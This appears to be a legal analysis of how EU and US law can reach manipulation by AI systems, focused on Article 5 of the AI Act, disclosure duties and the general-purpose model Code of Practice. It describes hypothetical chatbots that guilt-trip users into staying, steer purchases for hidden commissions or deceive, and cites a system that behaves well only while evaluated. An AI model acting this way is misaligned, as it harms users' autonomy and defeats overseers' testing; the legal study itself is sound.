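# Which laws can reach manipulation by AI systems: the AI Act, consumer protection, data protection and competition law compared

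## What counts as manipulation, and the questions each law asks

AI systems influence what people buy, what they believe and which services they keep using. Much of this influence is ordinary persuasion, which the law mostly doesn't restrict. Some of it, usually called manipulation, works by getting round a person's judgment or exploiting a weakness in it. Neither the European Union nor the United States has one general law against manipulation, so lawyers draw on the EU's AI Act, consumer protection law, data protection law and competition law. These four have different purposes, and a practice that breaks one may be lawful under the other three.

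### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she wants to cancel her subscription to a photo service. If the chatbot lists the features she used last month, gives the price and leaves the choice to her, it is using rational persuasion, because it offers reasons she can check. If it falsely tells her that cancelling will erase her photographs, it deceives her. If it withholds the photographs until she renews, it coerces her. She understands her position, but has only one option she can accept. If the chatbot has learned that she lives alone, and writes late in the evening that it will have nobody to talk to once she has gone, it manipulates her.

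*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) both treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Lies can bypass a person's judgment, but so can true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by bringing up real recent crashes. A law that forbids only false statements would largely fail to cover this kind of manipulation.

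It is harder to say what the other forms of manipulation have in common. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits vulnerabilities in decision-making. People fail to resist such influence because they do not see it. But nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, and most people would call them manipulative. The lonely chatbot uses a guilt trip, so a test that required concealment might well miss it. Rival accounts describe manipulation as trickery, which induces a faulty belief or emotion, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. Trickery fits a fake countdown timer and pressure fits the pleading chatbot, but neither account covers both comfortably. Some philosophers have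 given up on a strict definition.

Manipulation has no single legal definition, and each law has its own test. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who has proposed a right against manipulation, argues that an approximate definition is enough if it identifies the forms that governments should regulate. A useful definition is influence that works by bypassing a person's judgment or exploiting weaknesses in it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulative tactics in language models, uses nearly the same wording.

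### Four situations

Four situations bring out the differences between those tests.

The first involves an AI companion, a chatbot that a company designs or markets for an ongoing personal or emotional relationship. The user says goodbye, or tries to close the account, and the companion pleads with her to stay. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, sees a particular danger when the system serves a company's profits while the user looks for emotional support. Krook also warns that the damage can build up over months of conversations that each seem insignificant.

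An assistant can also steer purchases. Suppose a user asks which vacuum cleaner to buy, and the assistant plays up her worries about allergies to move her towards one that earns the assistant's operator a commission, although she still compares the options, decides and pays.

A shopping agent takes over that last step and chooses for its user. If it passes over cheaper offers, it may not have influenced her judgment, because she left the judging to it. Philosophers distinguish between tampering with someone's mind and changing the situation around them, and the agent does the second. It is debatable whether that is manipulation in the sense just given, but the user's loss is the same either way.

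The last situation is a chatbot that shifts political views. Nobody buys anything, and the user may suffer no quantifiable harm.

### What each body of law protects

The European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), or AI Act, aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, from the harmful effects of AI systems while supporting innovation. Article 5 bans certain practices, including some forms of manipulation. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act.

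Consumer protection law is much older and is meant to keep bargains honest and voluntary. Dickinson (2025), in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, traces it back to fifteenth-century English quarrels over undelivered wool and spoiled wine, and finds that ever since, sellers have had a duty not to deceive and buyers a duty to look out for themselves. The main EU statute is the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace it with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), which is not yet law. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online intermediaries, also includes a rule against manipulative interfaces on online platforms. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal law, and the states have their own statutes.

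Data protection law gives people rights over information about themselves. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) reaches manipulation through the personal data it uses. *Manipulation by algorithms* (Hacker, 2023) distinguishes two ways of exploiting a weakness. A trader can make everyone the same offer, such as a low opening rate that later rises steeply, and wait for short-sighted customers to take it. Or the trader can work out in advance who is susceptible and approach only them. The second method depends on information about the people targeted, so the GDPR is most useful against it.

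Competition law protects rivalry between firms so that customers have alternatives. The relevant EU rule forbids firms from abusing a dominant position, which means having enough market power to act largely independently of competitors and customers.

This division of labour resembles a position in ethics. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation, when it is wrong, is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Critics reply that some plainly wrongful cases may infringe no such right. Similarly, a victim may have no legal claim if the manipulation damages none of the interests that these laws protect.

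### The questions

The first question is whom each law covers. The AI Act binds the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. Consumer law binds traders in their dealings with consumers. The GDPR binds those who process personal data. If a law doesn't cover the party responsible, it can't reach the conduct, however manipulative. For example, a campaign group that runs a political chatbot and sells nothing is probably outside consumer law, but it may still be a deployer under the AI Act.

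Laws differ in whether they require intent, negligence or neither. Carroll and colleagues note that financial market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. In EU law on manipulation, an effect is generally enough. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, interprets Article 5 as applying even where nobody meant to manipulate. A negligence standard falls between requiring intent and requiring only an effect, and depends on whether the company took reasonable care over how its system influences people.

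The influence may also have to matter to a decision. Both the UCPD and the AI Act use the concept of material distortion, which means impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision enough that she makes one she would not otherwise have made. Under the UCPD, a practice need only be likely to have this effect on an average consumer, so an authority does not have to find a customer whose decision it changed. But the decision must be transactional, meaning that it concerns whether and how to buy, pay for, keep or cancel something, or to use a contractual right. This covers buying the vacuum cleaner but not voting. For AI companions, much depends on whether staying in a conversation counts as a transactional decision. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note that the DFA proposal would state in the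 text that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, which they regard as a clarification of existing law.

Another question is whether anyone must show harm, or only that harm is likely. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the wrong of trying to subvert someone's reasoning whether or not the attempt works, from outcome harm, which depends on what the person then believes or does. Article 5 of the AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes. It requires significant harm, meaning a serious adverse effect on health, finances or other interests, though the harm need only be reasonably likely. An assistant that talks a buyer into paying twenty euros too much has distorted her decision but is unlikely to have done her significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. That argument fits the AI Act poorly,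 because the Future of Privacy Forum reads the Act as requiring the effects on individuals to be significant in themselves.

Dominance matters only under competition law. A small companion app has no dominant position to abuse, however badly it treats its users.

That leaves the question of who can act on a breach, and what they can obtain.

### Orders, fines and damages

An authority or a court can order a company to stop. An authority can also fine the company or ask a court to do so, and the people affected may be able to claim damages. The UCPD, in the edition that Better Regulation publishes, has separate articles for enforcement, redress and penalties. This separation makes practical sense because an order protects future users but leaves the company with what it has already earned. A fine can take those earnings away, but the money goes to the state, and only damages compensate the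 person who overpaid.

The four bodies of law do not offer these equally. The AI Act has some of the largest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a breach of Article 5, but creates no right to compensation of its own. The GDPR lets individuals claim compensation for damage, including non-financial damage, and victims of a competition infringement can sue for their losses. In the United States, only the FTC can enforce the federal statute on unfair and deceptive practices, but many state statutes let consumers sue.

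A right to sue is worth little, however, when each loss is small. Dickinson thinks that sellers' concern for their reputation and the threat of private litigation provide most of the deterrence, but sees a place for public enforcement where buyers lack information or a lawsuit costs too much. Both conditions apply to the steered purchase, since the buyer may never learn about the commission and a lawsuit costs too much to be worth bringing over twenty euros.

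### Bans and standards

A legislator can ban specific practices or set a general standard for authorities and courts to apply. The European Union's UCPD (*Directive 2005/29/EC*, 2005) does both. Annex I lists practices that are unfair "in all circumstances", such as falsely stating that an offer will end very soon. An authority need not assess whether a listed practice influenced anyone. For all other practices, it applies open categories such as misleading and aggressive practices, and must assess the likely effect on consumers' decisions.

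A flat ban is easy to enforce and obey, but designers can switch to a practice that is not on the list. Manikandan, in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, reports this criticism of American rules on dark patterns, the interface designs that deceive, pressure or obstruct users into choices they would not otherwise make. One answer is to make the list easier to extend. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that under the DFA proposal the Commission could add deceptive designs by itself, whereas today only the legislature can change the annex.

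An open-ended standard can cover tactics that no legislator foresaw. Dickinson objects that words like "manipulation" and "impairment" are so vague that they cast doubt on truthful but very persuasive offers. The objection has some force, because philosophers have failed to draw a line between a persuasive assistant and a manipulative one. It is weaker where the statute also requires a distorted decision or significant harm, since a company can at least investigate those.

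The two types are not always easy to tell apart. The ban on manipulation in Article 5 of the AI Act operates much like a standard, because somebody must first establish distortion and significant harm. The Bundesnetzagentur therefore describes a case-by-case assessment. Yet Article 5 looks like a list of flat bans, and *Chapter II*, an independent online guide to the Act, stresses that not even the user's consent makes a banned practice lawful.

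### Why AI strains these questions

Most of these tests were developed for conduct that looks the same to everyone. A fake countdown timer, for example, appears on every customer's screen, and an investigator can photograph it. A chatbot, however, writes a message for one user based on what she has told it, and may never produce the same words again. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that EU law's average consumer standard, which assumes someone reasonably well informed and observant, helps when a system tailors its messages to individuals. Tailoring also makes evidence harder to gather. Law professor Lauren Willis, as summarised by Carroll and colleagues, warns that companies may generate so many different user experiences that they can neither monitor them all nor recover them later.

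Intent is also hard to apply to AI systems, because it may be that no person chose the tactic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out variations in content and notifications and keeps whichever ones hold users longest. Such an algorithm could end up using guilt trips without anyone at the company having thought of them. Language models can also learn manipulation without anyone choosing it, because they learn from human writing, which contains plenty of it, and developers then train them on human approval, which can reward manipulation that wins approval.

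Philosophers have proposed several ways to treat such a system, and the choice affects who is liable. If manipulation requires intent, the algorithm does not manipulate, and a statute built on intent may leave nobody liable. If effects are enough, the company is responsible for what its system does, including what it could not have predicted. On a middle position, designers are at fault if they did not take enough care to keep the system from influencing people in manipulative ways. That seems the fairest of the three to a company that tests its product seriously, but a court would have to decide how much testing was enough. Intent can also matter where the law does not require it. Willis observes that American courts still treat proof of intent as a key piece of evidence in deception cases, and there is little precedent on what intent means for an algorithm.

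## The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation, element by element

Article 5 of the AI Act contains two bans on manipulation. Point (a) bans certain methods, whoever the victim is. Point (b) protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them easier to exploit. Both apply only if somebody suffers significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

As adopted in 2024, point (a) covers placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it. The system must deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". These must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour by "appreciably" impairing the ability to make an informed decision. The person must therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant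 harm to them, another person or a group.

An authority has to establish every element, along with a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain the elements most fully. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 5 means. The Commission recommends reading the bans narrowly, partly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

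### How the ban lost its intent requirement

The Commission's 2021 proposal was much narrower, covering only subliminal techniques and only systems intended to modify behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, amendments from the European Parliament led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques and of harm to groups. Another change extended the ban to systems that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour. Parliament also added financial and economic harm, as well as people's social and economic situation in point (b).

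The proposal covered only physical and psychological harm, but did not require it to be significant. The final Act covers other kinds of harm too, but requires the harm to be significant, which makes it harder to establish. The legislators also made it easier to apply the ban without proof of intent.

The change on intent matters for an AI companion that pleads with departing users. Under the 2021 text, an authority would have had to show that the system was meant to distort behaviour, whereas the adopted text lets it rely on the pleading's effect on users. But the new wording on manipulative techniques includes the word "purposefully", which seems to bring intent back in, and much of the later dispute is about that word.

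### An AI system on the market or in use

The first element is easy to satisfy. A company places a system on the market when it first makes the system available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if the system is free or customers can reach it only through the cloud. It puts a system into service by supplying it to a deployer for first use, or by starting to use it itself. The European Commission interprets "use" broadly, as covering any later moment in the system's life and any misuse, whether or not the provider could have foreseen it. A company outside the EU is also bound if people in the EU use its system's output.

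The exemptions are narrow. Scientists may study manipulative techniques. Developers may experiment with them before release, but this exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes do not count as deployers. A fraudster who clones the voice of a victim's relative cannot rely on this, because the Commission does not regard crime as a purely personal activity. Releasing a system under an open-source licence does not take it outside Article 5 either.

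General-purpose chatbots are a harder case because their providers do not choose each use. The European Commission still expects providers not to release a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way. Providers should build in feasible and proportionate safeguards, such as safe design, user controls and restrictions on use, and should exclude prohibited practices in their terms of use. Deployers should not bypass those safeguards. If a small company builds a companion app on a larger firm's chatbot, both may have duties, depending on how much control each has over the system.

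### Subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques

Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness. The European Commission's examples include images flashed too quickly to register and messages masked by other sounds. It also gives looser examples, such as directing attention away from certain content or altering a user's sense of time. *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) notes that EU media law already bans subliminal techniques in advertising. Under that law, using the technique is enough for a breach, whereas the AI Act also requires distortion and harm.

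Ordinary chatbot conversations rarely contain anything a user cannot perceive. Krook considers whether a chatbot could prime a user subliminally by repeatedly returning to a theme such as the afterlife, but thinks this would be very hard to prove, partly because researchers doubt whether subliminal techniques work at all. The other two categories are therefore more important for chatbots.

The Act does not define "purposefully manipulative" techniques. The European Commission takes them to be techniques that are designed or objectively aim to influence behaviour in ways that undermine a person's autonomy. They typically exploit cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses. Examples include background audio that makes users anxious and highly persuasive messages that a system tailors to an individual using their personal data. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the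 ban to influence that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. An AI companion that guilt-trips a user can therefore qualify even if the user recognises the manipulation.

The guidelines also address tactics that a system learned from its training data or from human feedback without anyone asking it to. The European Commission considers that point (a) covers such a system even if no human intended it to manipulate anyone. On this reading, "purposefully" describes how the technique works more than what anyone at the company was thinking.

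Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The guidelines do not explain how to tell an incidental tactic from a learned one. Frequency and function seem sensible criteria. If a company's tests show that its AI companion pleads with one in five departing users, and that those users then stay longer, the company could hardly call the pleading incidental. It would have a stronger case if the companion had produced a single odd message in a million conversations.

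Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people. Grammatically, "purposefully" could apply to these techniques too, but the European Commission treats them as a separate category and does not require a purpose. One of its examples is a chatbot that imitates a friend's voice to carry out a scam. Another is a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, suspends its undesirable behaviour and resumes it afterwards.

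A chatbot that makes things up may fall outside the ban if its provider has told users about its limitations and built in safeguards, and if it is neither intended nor deployed for sensitive areas such as health or elections. The labels that other parts of the Act require on chatbots and deepfakes also reduce the risk of deception, but they do not guarantee that a system is lawful, since people may be deceived despite the label.

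### A different decision

Material distortion is a concept from EU consumer law. According to the European Commission, the distortion must substantially reduce a person's ability to decide for herself, so a slight nudge is not enough. The Commission sets a demanding standard for an informed decision, which includes understanding the available options, their risks and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. The woman buying a vacuum cleaner may know everything about the product and still not know that the assistant has played up her worries about allergies. Distortion can also affect how people form opinions and beliefs, so a political chatbot is not exempt just because nobody buys anything.

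Either an "objective" or an "effect" can satisfy this element. The objective can be the provider's or the deployer's, or can be implicit in how the system operates. It is separate from the system's official purpose, since few companies would describe manipulation in their instructions for use. The guidelines give the example of a chatbot designed to use hidden cues, or to exploit users' emotional dependence, to push them into seriously harmful financial decisions.

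The second route requires no such design. The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot built to encourage healthy habits. If it exploits some users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise excessively without rest or water, it may foreseeably cause a heart attack. The ban applies even though the provider did not intend this, because the chatbot can distort behaviour in this way and the provider did not take suitable precautions.

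According to the guidelines, an authority can act before the distortion happens if it has enough evidence that the system is likely to cause it or capable of doing so. It can draw on scientific knowledge and data about the system's real-life effects. This follows consumer law but is slightly at odds with the Act's wording, which refers to techniques "causing" people to take a decision. If a case relies on effect alone, a court might require evidence that somebody decided differently.

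The guidelines also adapt the average consumer test to personalised systems. An authority should normally consider the average member of the group that a system targets. If highly tailored messages make that difficult, the authority may examine the effect on a specific individual. It could then ask whether an AI companion's messages undermined a lonely user's judgment, even if they would not have affected most people.

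Shopping agents fit this element less well. When an agent chooses and pays on its own, its user makes no decision at that moment that anyone could distort. If the agent falsely tells her that it has found the cheapest offer and she approves the purchase, the statement may be a deceptive technique that affects her decision. If she gave it a general instruction to buy a product and it picks a more expensive one without telling her, this element is probably not met.

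### Significant harm

The Act does not define significant harm, so the European Commission says an authority should consider how severe the harm is, whether it lasts, who suffers it and how many people it affects. Death and serious injury qualify, while bruises and temporary discomfort generally do not. Short-lived effects may count if they occur often. Harm to people other than the user also counts, so a chatbot that incites someone to attack others can breach the ban.

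One kind of harm may lead to another, as when addictive design causes anxiety and the anxiety causes insomnia. Psychological harm may also accumulate without being obvious at first, for example over months of conversations with an AI companion.

The European Commission gives two examples involving AI companions. The first could be banned because it uses emotional cues to make users dependent on the service, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. The second has human-like features that make it more appealing and increase engagement, but it is allowed because it does not otherwise manipulate users in a way likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. The two products could look identical at release, and the difference might emerge only once the company or a researcher followed users over time.

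Small losses spread across many people are harder to classify as significant harm. The number of victims is relevant, but the guidelines also require the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". If a million buyers each overpaid by €20, the harm would therefore probably not be significant enough.

The ban covers harm that has not yet occurred only if that harm is reasonably likely. The European Commission considers whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what they did to prevent it. Providers and deployers are not responsible for harm from outside causes they could neither foresee nor control, such as depression caused by events in the user's private life.

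Krook uses the case of a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza to show how difficult causation can be to prove. His widow blamed the chatbot, which had promised to live with him in heaven. Krook argues that publicity about such cases has made this type of harm foreseeable. But the man was already in despair, so it would be hard to attribute his death to the chatbot alone.

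Krook treats the finding of the British inquest into the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell as a precedent for harm that accumulates. Recommendation algorithms had shown her more than 20,000 images and videos about depression and self-harm, and the coroner named the negative effects of online content in explaining her death. The finding shows that an official inquiry can trace a death partly to many small exposures, but the coroner was not applying the AI Act and the finding does not bind any EU authority. The Commission's later standard of a plausible link may help victims more, because it does not require the system to be the only cause.

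### Exploiting age, disability or hardship

Point (b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", if the objective or effect is to materially distort their behaviour and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It does not require any particular technique, so an open and truthful offer may breach it if it exploits someone's desperation. The Bundesnetzagentur's online summary wrongly applies the technique requirement from point (a) to point (b).

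Point (b) also does not require proof that a system appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that the people protected by point (b) already have a reduced ability to make such decisions. This is a sweeping assumption about older or disabled people as a whole, and the Commission qualifies it in places in its guidelines, for example by saying that older people "might" have reduced cognitive capacities. In practice, an authority would still have to identify the vulnerability that the system exploited.

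The guidelines interpret age to cover both children, meaning anyone under 18, and older people. One example is an AI toy that offers children digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Another is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and times unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. Examples involving older people include scams and the targeted sale of unnecessary insurance.

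Disability includes long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments. A therapeutic chatbot would exploit a disability if it steered people with mental disabilities towards expensive medical products. An app that disabled people cannot use does not exploit their disability, because it does not make use of their impairment.

The last category includes people living in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities. It can also include people in temporary difficulty, such as unemployment or heavy debt. The European Commission gives the example of an algorithm that uses low-income postcodes to aim advertisements for predatory financial products at people in dire need. Using the brand of someone's phone or the size of their city would not be enough, because these are weak indicators of whether a person belongs to a vulnerable group. Unintended bias does not automatically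 amount to exploitation, but a provider may breach the ban if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against such a group and that significant harm is reasonably likely, and does nothing about it.

Loneliness does not qualify under point (b), because anyone can experience it. A lonely adult whom an AI companion pressures into staying must rely on point (a), unless she also belongs to one of the protected groups. A 14-year-old could rely on point (b). The European Commission mentions human-like systems that foster unhealthy attachment in children, and says that harm which might be acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children. It recommends a precautionary approach where the evidence is uncertain. If a case seems to fall under both points, the authority should apply the one that matches the case's dominant feature.

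### What counts as lawful persuasion

The guidelines allow a system to persuade people by appealing to emotions as well as reason if it is open about its aims, gives accurate and relevant information, and leaves people able to evaluate what it tells them. Recital 29 adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not harmful manipulation in themselves.

The European Commission contrasts two systems that analyse customers' emotions. One does so with their knowledge, to give them better support, which is persuasion. The other manipulates customers by secretly detecting when they are most likely to buy and then offering them more expensive products. Part of the difference, according to the Commission, is that persuasion aligns the interests of both sides, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Secrecy is a better guide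 than that criterion, which is weak by itself because an honest seller also wants a sale that the customer might be better off without.

Informed consent may also mean that there was no manipulation. According to the Commission, a language course that uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if the learner knows about them and freely agrees. But if a practice meets every element of the ban, consent cannot make it lawful.

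Even clear manipulation falls outside Article 5 if it is unlikely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines mention security training that tricks employees with imitation phishing messages, and a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The smoker may suffer some stress, but the Commission considers this temporary and outweighed by the health benefit. The ban therefore does not cover a system that bypasses a person's judgment for her own good, unless it is likely to cause significant harm.

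### The dispute over "purposefully" and "significant harm"

Critics argue that these two terms exclude most of the manipulation people are likely to encounter. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) says that "purposefully" implies absolute proof of a manipulative purpose. It points out that chatbots can manipulate without anyone planning it, for example by flattering users or presenting opinions selectively. Accurate output can also manipulate. A chatbot might recommend a product in the middle of an apparently neutral answer, with the correct price and a working link, and still steer the user for commercial reasons. *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (Boine, 2025) also calls the ban under-inclusive, and blames mistaken beliefs in EU law about human rationality and free will.

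The objection about purpose is overstated, because point (a) expressly covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that was not their objective. Subliminal techniques are also only one of the alternatives it lists, although Li and colleagues describe it as applying only to manipulation that is intentional, subliminal and harmful. The guidelines also cover tactics that a system learned by itself. Some doubt remains because the guidelines are not binding and a court must give "purposefully" some meaning. A company could argue that its chatbot's flattery is a by-product of training, and the case might then depend on how good its safeguards were.

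Accurate output is not exempt either, because only deceptive techniques require false or misleading information, and a manipulative technique can work with true statements. The European Commission also cites a Court of Justice ruling in consumer law that accurate information may mislead through the way a trader presents it. The hidden product recommendation could therefore meet the technique requirement, but an unwanted purchase rarely causes the significant harm that the ban also requires.

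Defenders of the ban can reply that the harm need only be "reasonably likely", which lowers the burden of proof because an authority can act before anyone gets hurt. But the harm must still be just as large. An assistant that is certain to cost each user €20 falls below that threshold, while one that is reasonably likely to cost some users their savings meets it. On this point the critics are right about most everyday commercial manipulation.

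It is less clear whether the ban covers harm that is not physical, psychological or financial. Denemark (2025), writing about disinformation in *Regulating the Unseen*, finds support in Recital 29 for a broad idea of harm that might include interference with free will or informed decision-making. The Court of Justice has not confirmed this reading. Point (a) also already requires an impaired ability to make an informed decision, so if that impairment counted as significant harm, the separate harm requirement would be almost redundant.

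A chatbot that shifts people's political views may therefore fall outside the ban if it does no other damage. The guidelines mention broader social harm mostly as something that can aggravate harm to individuals. Under the guidelines, the ban would more readily cover a chatbot that uses migrants' discontent to push them towards violent extremism. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly suggests that automated profiling for political targeting could have a "significant effect" on citizens under the GDPR without causing significant harm under the AI Act.

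There is a case for a high threshold, because Article 5 keeps products off the market and applies to everyone who provides or deploys AI professionally. Without the threshold, it might cover a mildly pushy AI sales assistant. The European Commission sees the ban as a complement to consumer law, which has no such threshold and can deal with smaller losses. Relying on consumer law is reasonable for the vacuum cleaner buyer, but it offers little to voters, who are not acting as consumers.

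### Intent, harm and dominance under this ban

An authority does not have to prove that anyone intended to manipulate or harm users, so good intentions alone will not keep a company outside the ban. But when a system learned manipulative tactics that nobody asked it to learn, the test is close to a negligence standard, because much depends on whether the company could have foreseen serious harm and what it did to prevent it. A company that took care may therefore fall outside the ban.

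The harm requirement is the real obstacle. It demands no completed injury, but it does demand a serious one in prospect.

A company's market dominance is irrelevant to the ban. The Act applies the same test to companies of every size, and the guidelines assign responsibility according to who controls the system. A two-person start-up can breach Article 5 if its AI companion foreseeably drives users to self-harm, while a dominant platform whose assistant tricks millions of shoppers out of a few euros each probably does not.

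## The AI Act's other duties, and who enforces them

Manipulation that causes no significant harm is outside Article 5, but other parts of the AI Act may still apply to it. Article 50 requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess whether those models could be used for large-scale manipulation, but neither duty forbids manipulation itself.

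### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design interactive AI systems so that people learn, by the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give examples. A chatbot can introduce itself as an AI in its first message, or the provider can put a clear label near the text box. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant".

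A provider need not give this notice where the AI would be obvious to an average person, a standard modelled on consumer law's average consumer. The European Commission applies this exception only where almost no doubt remains, and not to systems open to the general public if children, older people or people with disabilities might find the AI less obvious. The provider of an AI companion on general sale would therefore have to give the notice, even if most users know it is an AI.

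One notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects AI companions to remind users periodically, because users may become attached to or dependent on the companion. A system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks or seems confused about it.

This is useful to a child who never understood that the companion was software, or to an adult who has begun to wonder whether a person is typing the replies. It is also easy to enforce, because an authority need not prove intent, a distorted decision or harm. A screenshot of a chatbot claiming to be human might be most of the evidence it needs.

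But disclosure corrects only the false belief that a chatbot is human, and a user who has become attached to one may not hold that belief. When a companion chatbot writes that it will have nobody to talk to once she leaves, she can know that it is a machine and still feel guilty. A reminder that it is an AI may interrupt a long session and give her a moment to reconsider. It does not stop the chatbot from sending such messages, and Article 50 does not require the company to make leaving easy. A company whose chatbot reminds users every hour that it is an AI could still breach the ban on manipulation.

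Article 50 also doesn't require a system to reveal whose interests it serves. The assistant that recommends a vacuum cleaner can disclose that it is an AI without disclosing its commission. Shopping agents must disclose more. The European Commission says an agent should tell the people it deals with on whose behalf it is acting, and should identify itself to its own user at key steps such as authorising a purchase. These disclosures would expose an agent posing as an independent buyer, but not necessarily one that acts for its user and also earns money from sellers.

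Article 50 also has rules on deepfakes, published text about matters of public interest and emotion recognition systems, but they add little protection against manipulation. A private conversation with a political chatbot probably doesn't count as published text. The Act defines emotion recognition systems as those that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so the definition doesn't cover an AI companion that infers loneliness from typed messages.

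Political chatbots may face stricter duties later. The Act classifies systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, so they must meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so it would probably not cover a general chatbot that shifts political views as a by-product.

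### Harmful manipulation as a systemic risk

General-purpose AI models can perform many tasks, and companies build chatbots, agents and other products on them. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers them a way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a provider may comply by other means. Signing does not create a legal presumption that the provider complies with the Act.

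CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories to the Code must always assess: loss of control over AI, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes harmful manipulation as the use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

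Unlike the ban in Article 5, this definition focuses on what a model could enable, so it can apply even if nobody has been harmed. But because it emphasises scale, it fits mass political persuasion much better than one AI companion's influence over one user. Thousands of companions pleading with their users might qualify if they amount to a strategic distortion, though a company could argue that they involve no common strategy.

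A signatory starts by developing risk scenarios. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, describes these as a way to anticipate how each systemic risk could arise. For manipulation, one scenario might be a campaign that uses the model to hold personalised conversations with millions of voters. The signatory then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. If the risk is unacceptable, it must introduce safeguards and repeat the assessment until the risk is acceptable. The chapter often requires at least state-of-the-art methods, but these are less settled for manipulation than for a model's ability to exploit a software flaw. A test of manipulation has to measure how a model changes people's beliefs or behaviour, and a short experiment may miss an attachment that takes months to form.

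Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test the model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator.

Before releasing the model, the signatory sends the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a report on the risks it identified, its analysis and its safeguards. The law firm BCLP says signatories must also report serious incidents after release, within two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadlines in the *Safety and Security Chapter* more relevant to manipulation are ten days for a death and fifteen for serious harm to a person's physical or mental health.

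The duty can make a company look for manipulation before anyone is harmed, which a ban enforced after the fact rarely does. But the duty applies only to the provider of the model. A start-up that builds an AI companion on somebody else's model has no such duty, even if the start-up's own instructions make the companion plead with users.

### Who enforces the rules

The original Act left most enforcement of the bans to national authorities and made the AI Office responsible for general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments moved supervision of many of the best-known chatbots to the AI Office. The Office now has exclusive power over most AI systems built on a model developed by the same provider or another company in its group. It also supervises systems that are part of a platform or search engine designated as very large under the DSA. National authorities supervise most other systems, and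 the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises those that EU institutions use.

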